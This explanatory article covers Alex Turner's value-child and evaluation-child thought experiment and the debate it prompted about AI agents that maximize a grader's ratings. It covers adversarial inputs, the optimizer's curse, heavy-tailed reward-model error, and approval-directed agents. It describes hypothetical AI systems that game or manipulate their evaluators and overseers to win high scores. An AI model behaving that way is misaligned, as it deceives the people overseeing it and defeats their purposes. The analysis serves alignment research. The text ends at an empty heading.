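# Value-child and evaluation-child: Alex Turner's thought experiment against AI that maximizes a grader's output

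## Two children and two ways to motivate an AI

Value-child and evaluation-child are two children in a thought experiment about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, introduced them in the essay "Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs". GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, dates the essay 18 November 2022 and lists Garrett Baker as co-author. Turner uses the children to argue against a common AI design, in which the AI aims to find plans that an evaluator will score highly. Turner thinks such an AI cares about the score but not about what the score is meant to measure.

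A mother has a son who has been goofing off at school and getting into trouble. She wants him to take his education seriously and have a good life, and she can choose what he will care about. She can make him care very strongly about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which makes him evaluation-child, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which makes him value-child. Turner calls both options "unrealistic but illustrative". No parent can simply decide what a child will care about, and how anyone would give an AI a particular motive is a separate question. Turner stipulates the two motives and asks where each leads.

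Each day both boys pick a plan for how to act. Evaluation-child carries in his head a reasonable model of his mother's judgment. He runs a plan past it, and the model goes over the contents, imagines the consequences, gives one sub-rating for hard work and another for good behavior, and adds them up. He then carries out the highest-rated plan he can come up with. Value-child has no such total to push up. If he foresees that a plan would have him slacking, he doesn't want to do it and drops it. (Turner's fuller account of how he thinks came in a later essay.)

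At first the two boys act the same. They study and behave well, and in both versions of the story the mother starts to relax. She is still smarter than her son, so the best way the evaluation-child can find to get a high rating for hard work is to work hard.

Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter and understands his mother better. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, slightly overrates plans that involve more time near the teacher. Evaluation-child's more accurate model of her includes this bias, so he puts a bit less effort into schoolwork and spends a bit more time around the gym, while value-child keeps working as before. Evaluation-child isn't rebelling, and he may not even know why these plans rate better.

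As the boys get much smarter, evaluation-child begins to study the model. He writes out his mother's evaluation procedure as pseudocode, a rough outline of a program, and finds flaws in it. Turner imagines him discovering that if he scribbles a strange sequence of runes on an unused blackboard and cocks his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns "10 million", where good plans used to get 8 or 9. This plan is an adversarial input, meaning that it gets a high rating by exploiting a flaw in the grader. An onlooker would call the 10 million an error, but evaluation-child has no reason to, because he cares about the rating itself.

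Value-child is also very smart by now. He sees that his values might drift and that he would then work less hard, so he looks for ways to prevent it. He sometimes makes mistakes, such as eating too much candy and ending up liking it more than he intended, but his values settle over time.

Finally, both boys become superintelligent. Evaluation-child can now compose an argument so persuasive that his model of his mother returns the largest number it can represent, and from then on his behavior has nothing to do with school. (In a footnote, Turner describes a worse outcome, in which evaluation-child builds a second AI to do the persuading.) Value-child may be transforming the world in some way that still reflects hard work and good behavior. Turner claims only that value-child has no motive to look for blackboard plans, since they involve no hard work. He says that something else could quite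 possibly go wrong, because the values of a superintelligence matter.

Evaluation-child's mother succeeded in giving him the motive she chose, and he acts on it at the blackboard as consistently as he did when doing his homework. More thorough training wouldn't have helped her, because it would only have made him care more about the rating.

### Actor, grader and diamonds

In Turner's AI example, diamonds take the place of good behavior. Designers want an AI that makes an enormous number of diamonds, and they divide it into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which rates each plan by predicting how many diamonds it would lead to. The grader may be a person, a trained model or a mathematical function. In the story, the boy is the actor, his model of his mother is the grader, and what he intends to do that day is the plan.

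This division leaves the designers with two jobs, which alignment researchers call outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment, in this setting, means finding a good enough grader. Inner alignment means training the actor so that it really does propose the plans that the grader rates as highly as possible. Write *G(p)* for the rating of a plan *p*, and *D(p)* for the number of diamonds the plan would in fact produce. A perfectly inner-aligned actor proposes

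*p\** = argmax *G(p)*,

where argmax means choosing the option with the highest score out of all those available. The designers care about *D(p\*)*, but *D* appears nowhere in the actor's decision. They get their diamonds only if the plan that comes first by *G*, out of everything the actor is able to think of, also does well by *D*. It isn't enough for the two to agree on ordinary plans, just as it wasn't enough for the mother that her ratings were sound where homework was concerned. The search also favors plans that the grader happens to overrate, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

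Turner holds that when the designers succeed at inner alignment, they have aligned the actor to evaluations rather than to diamonds. The actor may well make diamonds, since diamond-making plans sometimes rate highly, but only as a means to a high rating.

Turner treats evaluations of diamonds as a different target from diamonds, rather than a close proxy with a tolerable error. He illustrates this with two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink diamonds and the other white. Turner expects that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that an AI that cares about evaluations of diamonds wouldn't, however good the evaluations were to begin with. This is an appeal to intuition and proves nothing by itself.

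### What counts as grader optimization

Turner calls this arrangement grader optimization, meaning that the agent mainly or only tries to make the grader's output high. The term describes what motivates the finished agent, and it doesn't cover several practices that sound similar.

Designers can grade an AI during training. For example, they might watch an agent move around a room and give it a reward of +1 whenever it touches a diamond. The reward changes the agent's internal workings, and the agent ends up caring about whatever those changes produce. It could end up caring about diamonds, and it need not care about the reward or the function that computes it. Turner doesn't object to using a grader to train an AI to care about diamonds.

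An AI can maximize a grader's output without physical tampering, which means interfering with the machinery or people behind its grades to make them issue higher ones. Evaluation-child never tampers with his mother, and a grader need not exist in the world. Turner's example of a grading rule is how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. An AI could pursue that rating even though Einstein is dead.

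The well-known remedy for tampering doesn't solve Turner's problem. Steven Byrnes (2026) describes the remedy in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, drawing on the alignment researcher Abram Demski. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, a set of training methods.) An agent that tries to maximize the output of its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome, will edit the function so that it gives higher numbers. If the agent instead judges plans with its current function, the plan to edit the function generally gets a low score. Demski suggested the same remedy for human evaluators, because the human as she is now would give a low rating to a plan to brainwash her. But Turner points out that evaluation-child already works this way, rating each plan with his current model of his mother. The blackboard plan still wins because it exploits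 the model at the moment of rating.

Grader optimization is harder to separate from ordinary planning, since people rate their options all the time. In Turner's example, he thinks of five plans for a day with his brother and chooses the one that sounds the most fun. He has used a rating, but he isn't a grader optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would evaluate as the most fun. On 26 December 2022, Turner added a clarification to the essay that the term applies only when the grader's output is the main or only quantity that the actor optimizes, not whenever optimization includes a grader.

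A quiz in the second essay applies the distinction to a man called Bill. In one scene, Bill finds the windows of his workshop shattered and his diamonds gone. He quickly considers whether to call the police, think of other explanations or stop deliberating, based on how each would affect his chances of having diamonds. In the other, all Bill has ever wanted is to believe that he has real diamonds, and he studies psychology and neuroscience to delude himself better. By Turner's definition, only the self-deluding Bill is a grader optimizer, although the Bill in the workshop also rates his options. So finding a scoring step inside a system isn't enough to show that the system is a grader optimizer, because that depends on what the scoring is for.

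### The proposals Turner wants to rule out

The clearest example of the proposals Turner has in mind is the approval-directed agent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes it in *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a wiki that had many articles on alignment. In his example, an AI called Arthur has a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to evaluate each action himself.

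Christiano expected agents like this to fail gracefully. If Hugh rated actions apathetically, Arthur would act half-heartedly, and someone would soon notice. If Arthur turned out smarter than Hugh expected, the only problem would be some wasted intelligence. Turner disagrees with that last claim, and evaluation-child is in effect the counterexample, since he uses his spare intelligence to find out what his mother misjudges. Christiano had partly anticipated this problem, granting that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. He proposed that Hugh's approval also govern Arthur's internal steps of reasoning, so that Arthur wouldn't try to exploit Hugh's errors.

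Turner makes an exception for small action spaces. An approval-directed agent searches over single actions, and there are exponentially fewer of those than plans. Adversarial inputs should be manageable when the agent has only a few actions to choose from, though the design may have other problems. But Turner expects a smart agent to find seriously adversarial actions if each action can be as rich as a three-paragraph description in English.

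Byrnes doesn't believe in the IDA methods that Christiano hoped would produce such agents, but he still wants to rescue the idea of the agents, and he uses human pride as a model. Someone who is proud of his honesty because a person he admires values it will usually recoil from tricking that person into thinking him honest, because the admired person, as he imagines them right now, would be appalled. Here an imagined evaluator seems to keep a person honest, whereas evaluation-child's imagined mother led him to the blackboard. Byrnes offers this as a clue and says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design.

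Turner's list also includes approval-based amplification, in which a human consults copies of the AI while rating its output. Training pushes the AI toward whatever this assisted human approves of, and the improved AI then assists in the next round. Turner's objection applies only if the trained agent comes to care about the assisted human's ratings as an end in themselves. Training on approval might instead give the agent some other motive.

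The list also includes some forms of indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely, though he didn't think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Turner rejects any version that has the AI optimize an idealized judge's evaluations, such as what a simulated civilization of wiser, superintelligent humans would say about each plan. Other versions aren't grader optimization. For example, an AI might correctly compute which program its designers would recommend in an altruistic and superintelligent branch of humanity, run that program and shut itself off, though Turner gives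 this almost no chance of working in time.

The thought experiment grew out of shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022. On their account, people and AI systems have many shards rather than a single fixed objective. Shards are learned influences on decisions that are active in some situations and not in others, like the pull toward candy that value-child accidentally strengthened. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects twelve essays on the subject, and the mother and her two possible sons first appear in the ninth. Turner then asked several readers what they had understood, decided that the point hadn't come across, and wrote the tenth, "Don't align agents to evaluations of plans", which has the list of proposals and a long description of value-child's first day at school with his new values. The eleventh, "Alignment allows 'nonrobust' decision-influences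 and doesn't require robust grading", discusses why value-child should do better. In the twelfth, "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two", Turner criticizes dividing alignment into an outer and an inner problem, though he doesn't criticize every version of that division equally.

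## Why maximizing an evaluation can defeat its purpose

Turner's argument against grader optimization has three premises:

1. The actor wants only high ratings.
2. The actor can search a vast space of plans.
3. No grader that people can train rates all of those plans correctly.

He concludes that the top-rated plan is probably one that fools the grader.

The premise about what the actor wants is the definition of grader optimization. The search is large because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each step has a hundred possible two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. Turner adds that it is probably far easier to construct a real situation that manipulates the person rating it than to construct a position in the video game Dota 2 that does, because a real situation can play on that person's insecurities and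 memories.

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against intelligence at the actor's level, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, which he doesn't derive. He also thinks simple goals don't help. If a superintelligent actor can search a large space of real-world plans, he expects it to exploit a grader for petting dogs, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe, just as it would exploit a grader for human values. He takes this as a sign that the problem is the design, not the difficulty of describing the goal.

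However, the premise about graders is too weak to support the conclusion. An overrated plan does no harm if the actor never finds it, or if a good plan still gets a higher rating. The argument also requires a bad plan that the actor can find and that the grader overrates enough to outscore every good one.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Their simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which usually has a positive error. On average, this overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85. With 30 options, the average overestimate is about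 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse weakens when the options really do differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, found that the average disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper had put the first of these figures at 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

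An actor's plans also differ in value, so a fairer example lets both value and error vary. Suppose that each plan's true value and the error in its rating are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the rating is their sum. Since value and error vary equally, each contributes half of a high rating on average. The best-rated of three plans has an expected true value and an expected error of about 0.6 each. For the best-rated of a million plans, both are about 3.4. The curse alone therefore doesn't make the choice a bad one, because someone who took the rating at face value would be badly disappointed but would still have a much better plan than someone who looked at only three.

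Now suppose that one plan in a million works like evaluation-child's blackboard trick, getting a rating of 10 million, and that such plans are worth zero on average. If the actor draws plans at random, it will almost never find one in three draws, but it will find at least one in a million draws 63% of the time. Whenever it finds one, it will choose it for its high rating.

| Plans compared | True value of the winner, ordinary errors only | Chance of drawing a plan rated 10 million | True value of the winner, with such plans in the pool |
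|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.0003% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 10 million | 3.7 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

More searching helps at first, then hurts, until the actor does no better than if it had picked a plan at random. Assuming that plans are drawn at random also makes the grader look more reliable than it is. Evaluation-child found his trick by studying how his mother's judgment works, which is much faster than trying plans one by one.

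Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation about how good the options are likely to be. In the example with ordinary errors, this means halving every rating. The forecast is then right on average, but the same plan still wins because the order of the ratings doesn't change. The blackboard plan also still wins, with a halved rating of 5 million. A grader could discount such flukes properly only if it knew about the flaw in advance. Turner makes the same objection more generally, arguing that the remedy assumes the prior and the estimates of uncertainty are sound, and that a wide enough search will find the places where they aren't.

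### Which errors are bad enough

Turner's argument therefore needs extreme errors, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically roughly how extreme. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats a rating as true value plus error and examines how the average true value of the options rated above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare, and error is called heavy-tailed if they do so only slowly. If error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value falls back to what choosing at random would give, because an enormous rating almost always comes from an enormous error. If error is independent and its tail is light enough, as with the bell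 curve, the average true value rises without limit, provided that true value itself has no upper limit.

The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that a learned reward model rates highly. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the language model's original behavior, hoping to keep it where the ratings are reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. The language model can behave as before almost all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high rating, which can raise its average rating without limit while the penalty stays close to zero.

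Kwa and colleagues also tested two fairly small open reward models. One model's ratings of 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the other's ratings of random text. (A test of the first model on random text was ambiguous.) A deliberate search for highly rated text reached scores of only about 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for the chat model's ordinary output. These scores are far below 10 million, which counts against assuming that every learned grader contains a blackboard trick. But the search covered only short texts, and a superintelligence could search more effectively. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors probably aren't independent of true value, in which case a light tail no longer guarantees a good result. They add that future reward models could have heavier tails.

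### How good a grader has to be

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argues that a grader can make mistakes as long as the actor can't exploit them. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI similarly says it would count the robustness problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people could permanently trick them into giving up 10% more in a trade. FAR.AI's researchers estimate only a 20% chance of meeting even this modest standard before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of meeting it afterward, and a 35% chance of never meeting it.

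Part of their evidence came from the board game Go. They had trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games. They had chosen Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since the game is about withstanding an opponent. Rating plans is a different task, but the result is a reason to doubt that a very capable grader will also be robust. These results and odds date from March 2023 or earlier. In the essay, they also consider how much an AI gains by fooling a helper system. They rate the risk as high when the AI trains on the helper's ratings, and lower when the helper only inspects the AI.

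Shah also suggests giving the grader more information. Turner tends to imagine a grader that receives a finished plan and has to infer the purpose of each step. Shah says a good grader would also have access to the reasoning that produced the plan, and perhaps to the AI's whole training history. It might then approve a plan without predicting every consequence, because it could see that the AI had made the plan in the normal way to achieve what people wanted. It could also reject any plan that would make the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match.

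Turner answers that people often find it easier to judge a plan than to invent one, but this advantage disappears when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs the plan to exploit the judge. He also doubts that people will be able to oversee all the thoughts behind a plan, and points out that whatever checks those thoughts could itself be fooled. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but I don't think they justify the 95% figure.

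Turner imagined a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years considering how many diamonds a plan would produce. He argued that some plan would damage their thinking and cause them to write down a huge number. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, responded with a more concrete grader. He would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error instead of opening it. Turner replied that Wei Dai would still be hacked unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust.

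That reply seems to overlook that a plan can't corrupt a judge who never reads it. The judge's decision about whether to read is therefore safe from the plan, though it may still be mistaken. But a judge this careful may return errors for most of the plans that anyone would want to use.

A correspondent of Turner's described a trivial grader that nobody can fool. It gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 to every other plan. An actor that maximizes this score will sit down and chew gum. Turner granted the point and narrowed his claim. He says people don't know how to build an agent that maximizes a score over real-world plans and picks one that does what they wanted and that they couldn't have specified themselves. A list of approved plans is safe because the designers have already done the planning.

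A commenter tried to avoid this problem with an idealized judge, a simulated civilization that could work out the best program to run and then approve only the plan "run this program and shut down". Turner agreed that this would work if the civilization only had to compare the plan's text with the approved one. If it had to understand what the submitted program does, he thought it could approve a dangerous one.

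### Repairs to the design

Turner considers and rejects several ways to patch the actor and grader. One is to make the grader smarter whenever the actor gets smarter. Turner doesn't see why that would help. He suspects that even a human-level grader can't withstand a human-level actor who cares only about the score, and a smarter actor would also understand the grader better.

Another is quantilizing, which means picking at random from, say, the top 1% of plans instead of taking the very best. This does well in the worked example, where the chosen plan is worth about 1.9 on average and the actor picks a blackboard plan only once in 10,000 tries, however many plans it compares. But that result depends on only one plan in a million being a blackboard plan. Turner asks what distribution the plans should come from, and whether any cutoff would give mostly plans that produce diamonds. If the distribution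 is uniform over everything an AI could do, he fears that a large share of the highly rated plans would involve building another, dangerous AI.

Putting a ceiling on the ratings rules out a score of 10 million. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. Turner accepts that some good plans would then get the top score, but he expects that many bad ones would too, so the actor would have no reason to prefer the good ones.

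A commenter suggested using several graders and choosing plans that they all rate highly. This would stop a trick that works on only one grader, but graders that learned from the same people may well share the same blind spots. The commenter suspected that a superintelligence would still find a plan that fooled them all. Turner objects that the actor would still be trying to fool its graders, even if there were ten of them.

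### Would a less thorough AI lose?

Wei Dai raised a practical objection to giving up argmax, which means choosing the highest-scoring plan. Dai argued that an AI that neither does this nor comes as close as it can will lose to a rival developer's AI that does in a fair fight, such as economic competition from an equal start.

Turner thinks this is backwards. An agent that searches every possible plan has to spend effort protecting its judgment from the worst plans its search can turn up. It would do better to skip large parts of the search and spend its time where good plans are likely to be. He says he usually considers at most three plans. Wei Dai asked whether such an agent would still be using argmax on the remaining plans. Turner thinks this description leaves out most of the work, which is deciding what to think about next.

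In the table above, an agent that stops after 100,000 plans beats one that compares 10 million, so Turner is right that more search can be a handicap. But this happens only because the grader has a disastrous flaw. If the grader makes only ordinary errors, the more thorough agent wins, so a competitor who built a sound enough grader would have the advantage that Wei Dai describes.

Another commenter argued that designers of practical AI will avoid argmax because it selects for noise, and will prefer something like softmax, which picks options at random but strongly favors high scores. Wei Dai didn't see how this would change the argument, since softmax would almost always pick a plan that scores 10 million over one that scores 7.

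### Building something that works against you

Turner also has an objection that doesn't depend on how likely a disaster is. He appeals to the non-adversarial principle, that nobody should build a computation that is trying to hurt them. Even if it never succeeds, it wastes computing power, like a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside that cools the bread as it heats. In grader optimization, the actor tries to trick the grader, the grader tries not to be tricked, and the designers hope the grader succeeds.

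Charles Foster, who had given Turner feedback on the essays, defended this objection in an exchange with Shah. He began with the stronger claim that a grader optimizer works against its own interests, so even an AI with bad goals would abandon the design if it thought about it. Shah disagreed, arguing that an agent can think its grader is mistaken only if it has some other standard to judge by. An agent with no other standard pursues high ratings and has no inner conflict. The man in Turner's quiz who only wants to believe that he has diamonds may be pitiable, but his goal is coherent.

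Foster conceded that he had claimed too much and agreed that it would be fairer to say that the human and the AI, taken together, are working at cross-purposes.

Shah thinks that this is just as true of a values-executing agent. Unless the AI's values match the human's exactly, the human tries to correct them while the AI looks for outcomes that score well by its own values but may score badly by the human's. Byrnes makes the same point with an AI that ends up wanting diamonds as it understands them, rather than as its programmer does. What the AI considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds may look to the programmer like an exploit. Byrnes says the conflict is "just off-stage", and the design seems free of it only if one forgets about the programmer.

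Foster still sees a difference when the designers succeed in giving the AI the motive they chose. A values-executing agent then wants diamonds and will use its intelligence to avoid being wrong about them. A grader optimizer still wants to manipulate the grader, so the designers also need a grader that it can't exploit. Shah accepts that these are two problems, but he suspects that both come from the difficulty of accurately evaluating what an AI proposes, and that overcoming this difficulty would solve both.

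By the end, Foster agreed that it isn't obvious which design is better, but he still found the values-executing agent more promising. He argued that even if people could read an AI's reasoning well enough to catch every attempt to fool the grader, they would have to keep catching them, because the AI itself would not want to stay restrained.

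## How value-child decides, and whether he too maximizes a grade

Foster prefers a values-executing agent, whose decisions depend on diamonds rather than on a rating of them. This assumes that such an agent can exist, which some of Turner's readers seemed to doubt. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner answers with a story about value-child's first morning at school after his mother has given him his new values. He calls the story speculative, and the boy would not notice most of what happens in it.

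Value-child sees his friends and waves, since the change didn't affect his fondness for them. They start talking about the video game Fortnite, and he cringes slightly. He wants to pay close attention in math, his first class, but he predicts that he'll be thinking about the game instead. Some part of him works out why. The conversation will keep bringing Fortnite to mind, and because he enjoys thinking about it, he'll think about it more and more until he is daydreaming at his desk.

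When he forecasts the class, he also mistakenly expects, out of habit, to listen only closely enough to avoid embarrassment if the teacher calls on him. That was true before his mother changed him, but it conflicts with what he cares about now, so he corrects it and predicts that he'll really try to concentrate. Trying won't stop the daydreams, though, so he looks for a cause he can control and finds that he is standing around with his friends. He feels only some discomfort and a wish for an excuse to leave. He asks a boy called Steven about the third math problem and starts walking away.

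Value-child does predict quantities about school, such as how much he'll learn that day, and he acts to raise them. But he never asks how hard-working he'll judge his plan to be, and his good opinion of it is a by-product.

### Values that steer the search

Turner thinks of a value as a collection of shards, or small learned rules. Someone who values candy has thousands of them, such as one that makes getting candy a goal when he is hungry, his blood sugar is low and candy is within reach. These rules influence what he does, but they needn't add up to a number. Turner therefore calls "maximize my candy value" a type error, because a value isn't built to provide a number to maximize. If someone did search for whatever activates the candy rules most strongly, Turner expects he would find some bizarre stimulus rather than a future full of candy. In his picture, values guide the search for plans,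 using the person's knowledge and planning ability, and nothing inside the person searches for ways to activate those values.

His other claim is that when an agent can think about its own thinking, its values also influence what it thinks about next, since that is a decision too. Suppose a diamond-making AI could spend the next hour looking for better ways to make diamonds, or simulating hostile superintelligences that would trick it into approving a useless plan. If it can predict what each option would lead to, it will work on diamonds, because the simulation would lead to fewer of them. A grader optimizer has the opposite incentive, because it aims for a high rating, even one produced by a trick.

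One commenter explained this by saying that an agent can ask what would happen if it carried out a given plan, and also what would happen if it chose its plans by a given method. An agent that asks only the first question will evaluate every plan it can generate, including the ones that fool it. If it also asks the second, it can see that picking the top-rated plan out of all of them is a bad method, and drop it.

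But an agent that worries about fooling itself needs some idea of what it would be wrong about. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suggested that the agent's everyday judgment is an attempt to approximate an ideal set of values. If the agent used this judgment to rate the plan "search widely and take whatever I rate highest", it would foresee errors in its own ratings and rate the plan low. Turner doesn't think people have any such ideal inside them, only shards. He doesn't need one for the diamond-making AI, because that AI is wrong if it expects diamonds and there aren't any.

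Turner also raises an objection, in the voice of the alignment researcher Nate Soares, that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner replies that an AI that cares about diamonds won't want to get "smarter" in a way that deludes it, and won't do so if it can see this coming. His reply depends heavily on that foresight, since the AI has to recognize a dangerous line of thought before following it far enough to be deluded.

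### The planning program

Turner sketched a program for such an agent, and warned that it leaves a lot out. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. Its world model predicts the consequences, and its diamond shard gives them a number based on how many diamonds they contain. The world model then generates five possible changes to the plan. The agent predicts the results of each change and keeps it if the number goes up. (As printed, the code checks the old plan again here instead of the changed one, which looks like a slip.) When the agent can't find further improvements, it carries out the plan. The plan may be to pick up a nearby diamond, or to run a different kind of search, such as one for better ways of making diamonds.

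This agent never looks at all possible plans, and a plan to hack its own diamond shard would get a low number because the world model would predict no extra diamonds. But if one of the five suggestions exploited a flaw in the prediction itself, the agent would accept it as readily as evaluation-child accepted the blackboard. It is safer only to the extent that such suggestions are rare. The program doesn't show why they would be, and Turner says he doesn't yet have satisfying code for an agent that reflects on its own planning.

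### Being fooled and wanting to be fooled

Both Bills in Turner's quiz rate their options, so watching them do it wouldn't tell them apart. Offering them a pill that makes whoever takes it believe he has a roomful of diamonds would. The Bill whose diamonds have disappeared from his workshop would refuse the pill because it wouldn't get them back, while the other Bill, the grader optimizer, would take it. He has been fooling himself since childhood, when he would imagine going to school and also having tons of diamonds, and briefly feel that he had found a wonderful plan.

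The LessWrong user tailcalled raised a harder case, in which value-child reads some popular neuroscience and learns that brain surgery can treat various conditions. He might decide that his lack of brain surgery is one cause of his distraction in class. He asks a friend to operate, and dies. He reasons as he did on the morning with the Fortnite talk, when he also traced his distraction to a cause and removed it, but this time he is badly wrong about the effect.

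Turner agreed that this could happen and that it would be a serious case of overrating a plan, but he claimed that value-child doesn't look for such plans. Value-child has good reason to catch a mistake about surgery that would leave him dead and doing no schoolwork, whereas evaluation-child has no reason to correct an error in his model of his mother if the error works in his favor.

Turner grants two further ways for value-child to go wrong. He expects that someone who wanted value-child to work less, and who controlled what he saw and heard, would fool him. Value-child's own shards could also mislead one another. A shard that values luxury goods might win over the shard that values helping others by stressing that buying a golden laptop stimulates the economy and so helps people. Turner thinks people usually call this motivated reasoning, and that it should disappear once an agent is smart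 enough to negotiate a settlement among its values. Until then, one part of value-child can produce adversarial inputs to another.

### Shah's challenge to the definition

Shah was surprised by Turner's program because it looked to him like an ordinary planner maximizing a grade. It seemed to suggest changes to the plan only to find ones that the diamond shard scores highly. He asked why, if this counts as grader optimization, it isn't an example that could work, and, if it doesn't count, what change to the program would make it count.

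Turner compared the program to gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small changes, each meant to reduce a measure of error called the loss. He argued that an agent that improves its plan step by step is very different from one that picks among the highest-rated plans in existence. Shah replied that treating gradient descent as a search for the lowest loss seemed a decent first approximation. Turner disagreed, citing distillation, in which a small network learns by imitating a larger one. If ordinary training already found the lowest loss the small network could reach, imitation couldn't improve on it. Shah didn't dispute this, but he didn't see why it mattered.

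Turner suggested that the program would become a grader optimizer if its diamond shard were replaced with one that cares about the output of a diamond grader. Shah wrote out both versions: the first agent uses its world model to predict how many diamonds a plan leads to, and the second uses it to predict what the diamond grader will output. Both agents choose plans based on a model's predictions, and Shah didn't find it obvious that the second would fail to make diamonds. If the grader gives low ratings to plans that would trick or replace it, the agent won't choose them. The case against the second version then depends on how often the grader would fail to recognize such plans.

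Turner replied that changing the shard would also change which plans occur to the agent. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about what he cares about. An agent rewarded in training for high grades would have learned tricks that work on the grader, and would readily think of studying how the grader works. An agent rewarded for diamonds would mostly think of plans involving diamonds. It might stumble on a plan that fooled it, but nothing in its past would have taught it to produce such plans.

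This is Turner's best answer, since it gives a reason to expect bad suggestions to be rare, which his program lacked. Shah accepted it but said it didn't help. If the difference comes from what training rewarded, Turner has to compare the two kinds of training, but his essays compare only the motives that result.

Shah wanted a definition of grader optimization that covers the systems people could plausibly get from approval-directed agents and related methods, excludes Turner's program, and implies a high chance of disaster that doesn't also apply to values-executing agents. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, which is why he had relied on examples. He offered several definitions but didn't think any of them was sufficient. One was that a grader optimizer plans around what the grader would output, whereas other agents use the grader only to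 favor or reject a plan.

The closest Shah could get was that the grader has to be complicit, meaning that it would approve of a search for ways to trick it. That excludes Turner's program but leaves the case of approval-directed agents unsettled, since a human overseer might well disapprove of such a search. Turner rejected the idea because the part that steers a grader optimizer is tricking a separate part that does the grading, rather than itself.

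When Turner suggested that they had largely resolved the disagreement, Shah said they hadn't. He still had no coherent concept that included approval-directed agents but excluded Turner's program, so he couldn't tell which step of Turner's argument he disagreed with.

### Byrnes's two kinds of grader

Byrnes drew a clearer distinction in the comments on *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. In one kind of mind, which Byrnes thinks everyone has, one part comes up with plans and another part grades them. In people, the grade is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea, so saying that people act on it is close to saying that they do what they feel motivated to do. In the other kind of mind, the agent also has a picture of its own grader, or of someone else's, and favors plans in which that grader gives a high score. Among people, this describes hedonists, who think about how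 to have very positive feelings about their own thoughts and do whatever leads to that. Byrnes felt that Turner mixed up the two, sometimes writing as if having a grader at all were the problem.

Turner said he kept expecting to disagree with this comment but didn't really. He had no objection to an AI with a part that grades its plans.

Byrnes's distinction also provides some of what Shah asked for. It separates an approval-directed agent, which wants its overseer's rating to be high, from the agent in Turner's program, which wants diamonds. But it doesn't show that the approval-directed agent is much more dangerous, which still depends on how easily it can fool its overseer, compared with how easily the other agent can end up with a wrong idea of diamonds.

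Byrnes thinks the kind of grader matters a great deal. He expects disaster from a grader that people write directly, that looks only at a plan's consequences, and that has to judge huge numbers of wildly unusual plans. He is less worried about one that grows more complicated through learning as the range of plans widens, and that can mark a plan down for seeming sketchy, whatever its predicted consequences. In a comment on Turner's next essay, he concluded that Turner was really opposed to simple graders that never change.

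Turner reported that he and Byrnes had talked further, and he attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He pointed to his December 2022 clarification of the term "grader optimizer". The clarification settles what Turner was objecting to, but it isn't the concession Byrnes had described. Under Turner's definition, an agent that cares only about its grade is a grader optimizer even if the grader is sophisticated and keeps learning.

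### Is sampling likely plans the same as argmax?

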